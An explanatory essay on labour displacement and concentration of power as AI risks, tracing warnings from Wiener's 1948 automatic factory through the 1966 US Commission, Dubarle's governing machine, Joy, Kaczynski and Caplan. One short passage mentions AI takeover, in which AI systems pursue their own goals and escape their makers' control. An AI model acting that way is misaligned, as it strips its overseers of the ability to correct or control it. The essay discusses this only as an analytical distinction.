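# Concentration of power and labour displacement as risks from advanced AI

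## What is meant by displacement of labour and concentration of power

Labour displacement and concentration of power are two of the harms that people fear from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Labour displacement means that machines take over people's paid work, whether or not those people find other work. Concentration of power means that a small group gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. Writers have warned of both since 1948, and have also come to share a related worry that AI could help someone manipulate legislatures, elections and other institutions. Many writers connect the two warnings because they think that people who are no longer needed as workers will also lose their say as citizens. Either danger could be real without that connection, so the two questions should be kept separate.

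### Artificial general intelligence

Most of the warnings concern machines more capable than any that existed at the time. Such machines are usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at or above human level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a similar definition in its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND point out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

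Another definition of AGI is based on cognitive ability rather than work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. The work-based definition is more useful for questions about labour and power, because a machine could score 100% on this scale before any employer had bought it.

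Because the term AGI is loosely defined, people disagree about whether it has been achieved. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his own view AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold. The science journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines met some older definitions several years ago but by others still lack essential faculties.

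### Tasks, jobs, unemployment and participation

A job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts, and arranging transport and sales. A machine that takes over the weaving automates one task. Whether anyone loses a job depends on what else the weaver did, and on whether cheaper shirts sell so much better that the firm needs the weaver for other work.

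Even specialists give very different answers depending on which of the two they have in mind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Some of the 69-year gap is the time employers would need to put the machines to work, but much of it seems to come from the wording of the question.

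The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), counts as displaced anyone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. This measure differs from labour displacement by machines because it includes people who lost their jobs to foreign competition or a slump, and does not capture cases where a firm stops hiring juniors but dismisses nobody. By this definition, 7.4 million people were displaced in 2023–25, of whom 3.3 million had held their jobs for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1% of that longer-serving group had work again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier.

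*How the Government Measures Unemployment*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, defines the unemployed as people who have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start now. Workers awaiting recall from a temporary layoff also count. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. The participation rate is the labour force's share of the population aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. A former typist who is applying for typing jobs is unemployed. If she stops because she believes that none exist any more, the Bureau classes her as a discouraged worker, who is outside the labour force, as students and pensioners without jobs generally are.

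The unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 5%. If two of the five stop looking, the rate is 3 out of 98, or about 3.1%, though nobody has found work. Something like this happened in the United States in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The participation rate fell by 0.1 percentage points to 61.8% (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

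One month of data is weak evidence, and a labour force can stop growing for reasons unrelated to machines. The economist Dean Baker, quoted by Xinhua, pointed to near-zero net immigration, which lowers the number of new jobs the country needs to keep unemployment steady. But the episode shows why a low unemployment rate cannot by itself rule out displacement. If machines took over a large amount of work, the people affected might move to worse-paid jobs or leave the labour force.

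### Substitutes, complements and the labour share

A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers the value of that worker's labour, and a complement if it raises that value. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the stylised example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises and employment falls, so the kiosks are substitutes for cashiers. Tawil also describes a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble in which individual employees with AI did as well on product-development problems as whole teams without it. The AI is a complement for an employee who stays and a substitute for the teammates whom the company might now do without. Because the two terms describe a machine's effect on a particular worker, they can't be used to sort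 technologies into good and bad ones.

For a whole economy the corresponding measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for working, as opposed to the part that goes to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Acemoglu and Restrepo start from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

The wage bill is everything that employers pay for labour. It equals the labour share multiplied by value added, which is the value of what the economy produces minus the inputs that firms buy from one another. Automation lowers the labour share because capital performs tasks that people used to perform (the displacement effect), but it raises value added because firms automate when doing so is cheaper (the productivity effect).

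Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. Machines then take over some of the work, and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. If output rises to 110, workers receive 55, so total pay falls by a twelfth although the economy has grown by a tenth. If output rises to 130 instead, workers receive 65, more than before, but the owners' income rises from 40 to 65. Total pay is unchanged at an output of 120. On this account, workers are most at risk from mediocre machines that are only slightly better than the cheap labour they replace, since these displace people without adding much to output. Total pay can fall through fewer jobs, lower wages or both, and this calculation does not show which.

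Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the labour share has not sunk towards zero over two centuries of automation because new tasks have appeared that people do better than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. In their model all tasks lie on a line of length one that runs from *N* − 1 to *N*. Capital performs the tasks up to a point *I*, and people perform the rest. In the simplest version, where each task's share of value added is fixed, the labour share is *N* − *I*, so it falls when automation raises *I* and recovers when new tasks raise *N*. With *N* at 1 and *I* at 0.4 the labour share is 60%, as at the start of the example above. Moving *I* to 0.5 cuts it to 50%, and raising *N* to 1.1 brings it back to 60%. They estimate that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. Economists' models of wages disagree about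 whether new tasks would still go to people once AGI existed.

### Concentration of power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, including when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Power comes in several forms, and AI could add to each.

Economic power comes from wealth and from owning things that others cannot do without. It could grow if income moved from workers to the owners of machines, if a few AI developers captured most of the gains, or if one country's economy far outgrew the rest. Political power is control over a state's decisions. Routes to it include coups, the slow erosion of democratic checks, surveillance of opponents, and companies' capture of the bodies meant to govern them. Military power is the capacity to coerce people at home, through automated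 policing, or abroad, through what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Stead and Hobbs add epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe. Most concerns about the manipulation of institutions fall into this category.

One form of power helps its holder get another. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that great wealth makes it easier to gain political influence, and that seizing a government would make it easier to amass wealth and control information.

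Power has always been unevenly distributed, so a definition of concentration needs a threshold. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire it, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dominant company doesn't meet this definition if a court can still break it up, nor does an elected government with very capable software if voters can still remove that government.

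It also matters who holds the power. In what researchers call an AI takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and their makers lose control of them. Warnings about labour and the concentration of power are mostly about a different danger, in which a few people hold power through AI systems that do what those people want. The two dangers overlap in places, and 80,000 Hours notes that checking AI systems for hidden aims guards against both. The first can also reduce the second, since a would-be dictator who suspected that AI systems might turn on whoever controls them would have a reason to hold back.

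Developers use this language too. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) wrote that either a few companies will hold future power by controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the latter is much better. This framing leaves out governments, which already command armies and police. A head of state with obedient AI systems would depend less on the generals and officials who can now refuse an order.

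### The proposed link between the two risks

Leverage is people's ability to make rulers and owners respond to them because these need their work, taxes or service. Large undertakings have always required large numbers of willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, by the figures that 80,000 Hours gives, and anyone who wants to do something on that scale must persuade the workforce that it is at least acceptable. Governments have a similar interest in their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. The argument that displacement leads to concentration of power says that this dependence could end, and it has three steps:

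1. AI replaces workers across most of the economy.
2. Rulers and owners then need people less, because machines supply the labour, and the companies that own the machines supply the revenue.
3. People lose leverage. A strike costs the owners little, a government can neglect its citizens without growing poorer, and, if armies and police forces are automated too, an uprising has little chance.

A reader can doubt any one of the three steps and still accept the others. Tawil sets out two positions against the claim that AI will replace workers. Some experts expect unreliable systems and slow-moving firms to stretch the change over decades, and others expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Job losses alone would not necessarily make rulers and owners need people less. Stead and Hobbs list people's market power, their role in armed forces and their cooperation in governing alongside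 their labour, and a state that had automated its offices might still depend on human soldiers. People who had lost their economic value might still keep their influence through elections, courts and a free press, and 80,000 Hours expects those who have power now, including voters, to try very hard to keep it. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps held, would put the chance of all three at about one in three.

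Either risk can also occur without the other. A small group that controlled military AI could seize a state where nearly everyone still had a job, and a country could automate most of its jobs and vote to share the proceeds. Evidence for one risk is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

Many predictions about labour displacement and concentration of power have the form "if machines can do this, then that will follow", and were made when no machine could. If the consequence has not appeared, that counts against the prediction only once machines have the capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, the date it is widely used, and the date it measurably changes society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors lagged by two to four decades, though software can spread much faster. To judge a prediction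 fairly, a reader has to establish which of these dates its author meant. Parts of the reasoning can be tested earlier, for instance by checking whether the labour share falls in industries that automate with existing machines. A prediction that names a year can turn out to be wrong, but if the author can always reply that the machines are not yet good enough, no evidence could ever count against the prediction, and it deserves little credit for not having been refuted.

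## 1948 to 1966: the first warnings of mass unemployment and an official verdict

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1948 that computers could make most people's labour worthless, and in 1949 he guessed when this might happen. By 1964 a group of American writers, scientists and activists believed that the change had begun. A commission appointed by the US president reported in 1966 that the unemployment of the time had a different cause. Part of Wiener's warning has long been easy to check because he gave dates, but the rest depends on machines that did not exist in his lifetime.

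### Wiener's automatic factory

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject through work on anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft in the Second World War flew so fast that a machine had to take over from people the job of computing where to aim and passing on the predictions. This work led to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener pointed out that a fast computer could run a factory. Instead of taking in and printing out numbers, it could read photoelectric cells and thermometers, drive motors, and use further gauges to check what the motors had done.

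Wiener called this a second industrial revolution. The first had devalued the human arm, because an American pick-and-shovel labourer could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first. But he wrote that once the second revolution was complete, a person of ordinary or lesser ability would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

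In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". Because the machine works without wages, he argued, anyone who competes with it for the same work has to accept a slave's terms. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and he expected the slump to ruin many industries, possibly including those that had automated. He thought individual owners would automate anyway, since nothing in business custom stopped them from taking a quick profit and getting out before the crash.

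He also addressed practical objections. The largest computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he thought a standard model built in batches of tens or twenties would cost tens of thousands, and a smaller one, good enough for factory control, a few thousand. Programming, which he called taping, was highly skilled work, but a factory needed to pay for most of it only once. He expected offices to be affected too, because cost data could pass straight from the assembly line to the computer, along with much of the filing and correspondence. He exempted businesses too small or too varied to justify the expense, such as the corner grocery and garage, and he thought farm labourers were partly protected by the ground they had to cover.

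On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. A leading industrial corporation had just asked Wiener whether it should start making control machinery. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he described the advice he could have given, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments and motors, and program it for each industry. That would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", for example an automatic car assembly line. He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. If a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the armed forces, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

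Wiener had refused the company's request, but he expected others to have the same idea soon. He therefore offered to support Reuther's union without payment, whether it chose to help produce the machines and secure the profits for labour or decided that the ideas should be suppressed completely. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an employer with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the technology.

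Before 1948, Wiener had already spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions. They listened sympathetically but agreed with him that union officials, trained in shop-floor disputes about wages and conditions, were unprepared for a question about the existence of labour. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between Wiener and Walter Reuther from 1949 to 1952, and Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, records that Wiener also met business managers and public policy makers to discuss rules that might limit the harm.

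Reuther came to give warnings much like Wiener's. In 1955, when he was also president of the CIO, he told a congressional committee about an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117. According to Time's *Automation*, he warned that without planning the country would drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression".

In the 1954 edition of his book, Wiener kept the estimate of ten to twenty years but said he was less pessimistic than before, because managers at two large meetings had seemed aware of the social dangers. In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". Many people agreed with him by then. The Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) observed that concern about automation had become quite general, and George Meany, the head of the merged union federation AFL-CIO, told its convention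 that automation was becoming a curse. Time's *Labor Smash the Machines* treated this as a strange claim when 70 million Americans had jobs.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) published a memorandum whose 26 signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and the writer Michael Harrington. Two of the three revolutions in the title were nuclear weapons, which had made war useless for settling conflicts, and the worldwide demand for human rights. Most of the text concerned the other revolution, "cybernation", the signers' term for combining computers with automated, self-regulating machines. They expected it to produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour.

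Their central claim was that cybernation breaks the link between jobs and income. In an industrial economy, most people get the right to consume by holding a job. Someone who loses that job to a machine falls back on small welfare payments and becomes what the signers called a "minimum consumer". Goods that this person would have bought go unmade, other workers lose their jobs, and they too cut their spending. The economy could then have idle factories and poor people even though it was capable of supplying everyone. Wiener had predicted that automation could ruin the industries that adopted it, and the signers described how that might happen.

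The signers offered a good deal of evidence:

- Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average.
- A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the annual wage of the worker it replaced.
- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s. It was about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers.
- Official statistics showed 4 million people out of work, but the signers estimated that over 8 million wanted jobs, because many had stopped looking.
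- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts.
- Military and space spending absorbed a tenth of national output and directly supported 6 to 8 million jobs, so the underlying position was worse than it looked.

The point about people who had stopped looking was sound, because the unemployment rate leaves discouraged workers out. The productivity figure was much weaker evidence, because three years are too few to establish a trend. Too little spending by people and governments could also have explained the high unemployment. The signers knew this view but rejected it, arguing that in recent years it had "proved impossible to increase demand fast enough" to employ everyone, and that the task would become harder each year.

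*The Triple Revolution* proposed, as its main remedy, an adequate income for every individual and family as a right, whether or not they worked. This would replace the patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief. For the transition, it proposed training 100,000 additional teachers a year, spending $2 billion or more a year on public works, and building 700,000 to 1,000,000 low-cost homes a year. Democratically controlled planning agencies would direct the process. The signers wanted more cybernation, but they would have let the government use its licensing powers to regulate the speed. Some of the transitional proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the era of full employment was over. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, made this objection in a footnote, saying that the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one of abundance.

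The memorandum describes the unemployed as "voiceless" and calls for trade unions to organise them, which implies that people lose some of their influence when they lose their work. Its signers also expected that people with a secure income, once released from unfulfilling labour, would be free to become citizens. This hope depends on someone granting the income first, and the memorandum does not explain what would compel the machines' owners to agree. Wiener was more pessimistic about this, since he thought that his own science was already contributing to the concentration of power.

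### The Commission's verdict

Congress asked the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress for an official answer in August 1964, when unemployment stood at 5.1%. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the MIT economist Robert Solow, known for his theory of growth, the sociologist Daniel Bell, and Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer maker IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, appeared in February 1966 and dealt only with the next ten years.

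The members rejected the view that the country would soon produce so much that paid employment would become obsolete. They looked for signs of a technological revolution in output per hour of work, where they reasoned any large change should appear. In the private economy, it grew by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside agriculture, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%, so a good part of the acceleration came from farms, where the new equipment included cotton pickers and combine harvesters. The members took the change seriously, since at 3% a year output per hour doubles in about 24 years. But they found no sharp break with the past and expected none in the coming decade.

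Their explanation of unemployment in chapter 2 starts from simple arithmetic. If each hour of work yields more, and more people want jobs, the country has to produce and sell more each year merely to keep the unemployment rate where it is:

growth in output needed = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours per worker

The Commission expected output per hour in the whole economy to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%. Working hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Output would therefore have to grow by somewhat more than 4% a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long.

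By this reasoning, unemployment had risen in the late 1950s because total demand for goods and services had grown too slowly. Output growth fell from 5.2% a year in 1947–53 to 2.4% in 1953–60, while the labour force was growing faster than before. Another 0.4 percentage points of growth each year would have prevented the rise. The Commission concluded that the high unemployment was "the consequence of passive public policy" and that the pace of technological change had not made it inevitable.

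The strongest evidence for this conclusion came from events while the Commission was at work. The government cut taxes in early 1964, people and firms spent more, and by early 1966 unemployment was down to 4.0%. This was close to a direct test of the claim that demand could not grow fast enough. Employment grew by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, so the fall in unemployment was not due to people giving up looking for work.

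In 1965, during the expansion, unemployment fell most among the least educated. It fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had gone no further than high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made the least educated unemployable, employers should have run short of skilled workers while leaving the unskilled idle. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start at the front and take as many people as they need. Education affects a person's place in the queue, and total demand determines how far down it employers go.

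The Vietnam War complicates this evidence because, as the members acknowledged, military spending was adding to demand by the time the report appeared. But the source of the demand makes little difference to whether machines had made workers unnecessary, since employers still needed more people when somebody was willing to pay for more output. The war does lend some support to the narrower claim in "The Triple Revolution" that military spending was propping up employment.

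The Commission accepted that machines displace workers, but argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". On farms, output per hour had grown by 5.7% a year while output had grown by only 1.4%, and the number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many who left had little schooling, met racial discrimination, and moved from rural poverty to urban ghettos. Unemployment averaged 3.9 million in 1964, but 14.1 million people were out of work at some point that year.

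The Commission therefore proposed three kinds of help. The government would manage total demand to help people with reasonably attractive skills. It would become the employer of last resort for those whom employers were least likely to hire, through a five-year programme that would begin with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. The Commission estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with relatively low skills. It recommended an income floor for those who could not or should not work.

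Welfare rules at the time took away a dollar of benefit for every dollar a family earned, in effect a 100% tax on work. The Commission asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance", or negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay people whose income fell below a set level and reduce the payment by only part of what they earned. The versions under discussion cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. The Triple Revolution had also called for a guaranteed income, but for everyone, because its signers thought jobs were disappearing. The Commission believed that nearly everyone could and should earn a living, and that the country was now rich enough to support the rest.

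Reuther and two other union leaders, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, signed the report but added a comment saying that it lacked urgency. Two more members joined the comment. They agreed that the problems of the next decade were not "unsolvable economically" and said that the obstacles were political. Reuther had retreated considerably from his position in 1955, when he had spoken of a catastrophic depression.

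### How the predictions fared

The depression Wiener predicted did not come within the period he gave. The Commission reported 4.0% unemployment more than sixteen years after his letter to Reuther, and the remaining three years of his range brought no depression. His shorter estimate, for the event of war, also failed. The United States went to war in Korea less than a year after the letter, and about 3% of the labour force was unemployed when that war ended. In the 1954 edition, he tied the shorter estimate to a war with a major power like Russia, and no such war occurred.

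The Triple Revolution gave no year for the end of full employment, but it described the process as already visible and said that Black unemployment could not be expected to fall substantially. Events contradicted that forecast within two years, and the Commission found that Black workers had gained more than proportionately from the expansion. The Commission, however, was too optimistic. It projected that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, assuming 3% unemployment. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show about 86 million employed that year and unemployment of 8.5%, during a recession that followed a steep rise in oil prices.

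In 2013 Jonah Sinick reviewed Wiener's predictions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, which wanted to know how well people can foresee the effects of such technology. In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* he judged that they "appear naive", at least with hindsight. Unemployment was around 6% when Wiener was writing and around 7% in later decades. Sinick thought Wiener had trusted one argument that felt strong (employers will dismiss people whose work a machine can do) and had neglected the history of earlier inventions and standard economics.

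Sinick quoted an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to show what standard economics predicts. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour to make and a bun takes 1, so 30 units of labour produce 10 hot dogs in 10 buns. A machine then halves the labour needed to make a hot dog. If nobody changed jobs or bought more food, 10 of the 30 units would be idle. But 5 units can move from hot dogs to buns, and the 30 units then produce 15 hot dogs in 15 buns, so everyone still has work and there is 50% more food.

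The example depends on three conditions. First, people must want the extra food and be able to pay for it, which is the Commission's point about total demand. Second, the displaced hot-dog makers must be capable of making buns. Such moves can fail, as they did for the farm workers who ended up in urban ghettos. Third, bun-making must still need people. If a cheaper machine made both products, this small economy would have no work for the 30 units of labour, however many hot dogs people bought. Whether people would still find paid work where their disadvantage relative to machines was smallest, and at what wage, is a separate question in economic theory.

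A reader replied to Sinick that nothing had falsified Wiener's statement about having nothing to sell, because Wiener was taking the second revolution "as accomplished". He was describing a world in which machines can do any job that a person of average intelligence can do, and no such machines existed in 2013. Sinick answered that Wiener must have had a short timescale in mind, because he was already approaching unions. The reader had found no place where Wiener gave a timescale.

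The letter to Reuther settles that point in Sinick's favour, though the reader was right about the sentence in *Cybernetics*. Wiener made two very different predictions, a factory without employees and a machine that can replace the average mind, and did not keep them apart. The hot-dog argument is a good answer to the first but a poor one to the second. Wiener was also wrong about the timing of the factory. The Commission still expected the number of machine operators and similar workers to grow from 12.9 million in 1964 to 14.8 million in 1975. So the technology fell short before anyone could fully test the economics. In the partial tests, on farms and in coal mines, displacement was severe but did not lead to mass unemployment.

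Another reader of Sinick's review objected that the unemployment rate was the wrong measure, because the participation rate of American men had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. Sinick replied that more young people were studying, men were living longer past retirement, and women's participation had risen by about 25 percentage points, which left fewer households dependent on a man's wage. These changes make it hard to attribute the decline among men to machines, though machines may have had some effect. For men and women together, participation was about 59% in 1948, peaked at about 67% in 2000 and was 61.8% in November 2026. Unemployment that month was 4.0%, the same as when the Commission finished its work.

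Factory employment, which was Wiener's main concern, has changed far more. Manufacturers employed 17.3 million Americans in 1964, about 30% of employees outside farming. The number peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979 and was below 13 million, or roughly 8%, in 2025. Imports and automation each account for some of this decline. Another reader of Sinick's review pointed out that a worker who leaves a unionised factory for a job at Walmart appears in the unemployment figures only briefly, if at all, but may have fallen out of the lower middle class.

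## 1948 to 2018: early warnings about who would control the machines

Wiener forecast factories without employees but did not settle who would gain power from the machines. One of his first reviewers took up that question in 1948, and a programmer, an economist, a philosopher and the founders of an AI company returned to it over the next seventy years. Some of them feared that a few people would gain too much power, while others worried that dangerous technology would spread too widely.

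### A machine for governing

On 28 December 1948, two months after *Cybernetics* appeared, *Le Monde* printed a review of it by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, under a headline announcing progress towards a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any true computers existed at that date, and none in France.

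Dubarle imagined a machine that would combine figures on production and markets with what was known of people's average psychology, and compute how a situation would most probably develop. Its results would be probabilities, as the wartime predictions of an aircraft's path had been. Politics would then resemble the games studied by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game at once. It could, without using violence, leave everyone else to choose between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

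Dubarle also saw why this might fail. People change the rules of the game as they react to it, and the Gallup poll had just misjudged the American presidential election. He thought predictions about people could be stable only if most of the players were ignorant and a skilled player exploited them, or if most had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few. A governing machine would therefore work best on a population that had already lost or given up its ability to respond. He feared a world state that would be "worse than hell for every clear mind".

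Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the danger was that the machine could be "used by a human being or a block of human beings" to control everyone else, since it was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. Political leaders might also do without the machine and adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. Wiener believed both sides in the Cold War were already doing this, through officials who applied game theory mechanically. He also took seriously a suggestion by Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, that a chess-playing machine could be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations.

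Wiener thought people were protected for the time being because machines could not take account of the enormous variety of human behaviour. They could dominate only a society in which individuals hardly differed. This is a technical limit, so it offers less protection as machines improve. Dubarle himself became more sceptical. In a 1950 article that Triclot quotes, Dubarle wrote that the means for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it.

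Wiener discussed factories and governing machines in the same book, but Dubarle's argument did not depend on unemployment. The state he described becomes powerful because it knows more than its citizens, which could happen even if they all still had jobs.

### An elite that no longer needs the masses

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the two dangers together in a widely read essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and had learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy considered the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

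Kaczynski assumed machines that can do everything better than people can, and considered two outcomes. In one, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complex for people to run without them. Switching them off would then amount to suicide. In the other, people keep control of the machines, but a "tiny elite" controls the large systems. He thought this was already the case, but expected the elite to gain better techniques for controlling everyone else, and the masses to become "superfluous" because nobody would need their labour. A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, with the status of domestic animals.

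This passage contains the whole argument that people who lose their work to machines also lose their leverage, but Kaczynski supported very little of it. He did not explain why a small group, rather than the state or millions of shareholders, would own the machines. He also did not say what voters, courts and armies would do while machines were replacing people, or why members of the elite would not compete with one another for popular support.

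Joy paired Kaczynski's passage with an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. But he added that governments could use taxes to support people "in high style on the fruits of robot labor", perhaps for a long time. This would solve the problem of income if governments still answered to citizens who no longer produced anything, which Kaczynski's passage puts in doubt.

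Joy's main fear was almost the opposite of Kaczynski's. He feared that an individual or a small group could cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's essay was chiefly about destructive self-replication. Joy thought that intelligent robots were possible by 2030, and that a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, which build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years. Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by 2020.

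John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who study how people use technology, replied in a chapter of *The Invisible Future* that forecasts like Joy's follow the technology and neglect how society reacts to it. They recalled that Einstein and Oppenheimer, neither of them an enemy of science, had given early warnings about nuclear technology. Brown and Duguid's objection is stronger against Kaczynski's scenario than against Joy's, because a population that is slowly losing its work has years to organise, vote and legislate, while a single laboratory accident might leave no time to react.

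### How long a tyranny could last

A small group that seized power with the help of machines might later lose it, as earlier tyrants have. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this possibility in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a preview on the economics site Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan wanted to know whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident.

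Caplan thought the main weakness of totalitarian regimes was succession. Leaders die, and their successors may not share their convictions, especially if they have seen how people live in freer countries. A regime could shield its future leaders from such influences, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. This dilemma lasts only as long as the regime has rivals. Caplan concluded that the main technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem, and that the main political danger was movement towards world government.

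One reader of the preview objected that a world government would also deprive a would-be despot of a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers. That is a fair point about how a tyranny starts, but people already living under a tyrannical world government would have no other country to flee to or learn from.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). In the chapter he lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, because 25% of anything higher would exceed the 5% total. Caplan admitted that the numbers involved guesswork, but they show that his worry depended much more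 on the disappearance of rival states than on any particular machine.

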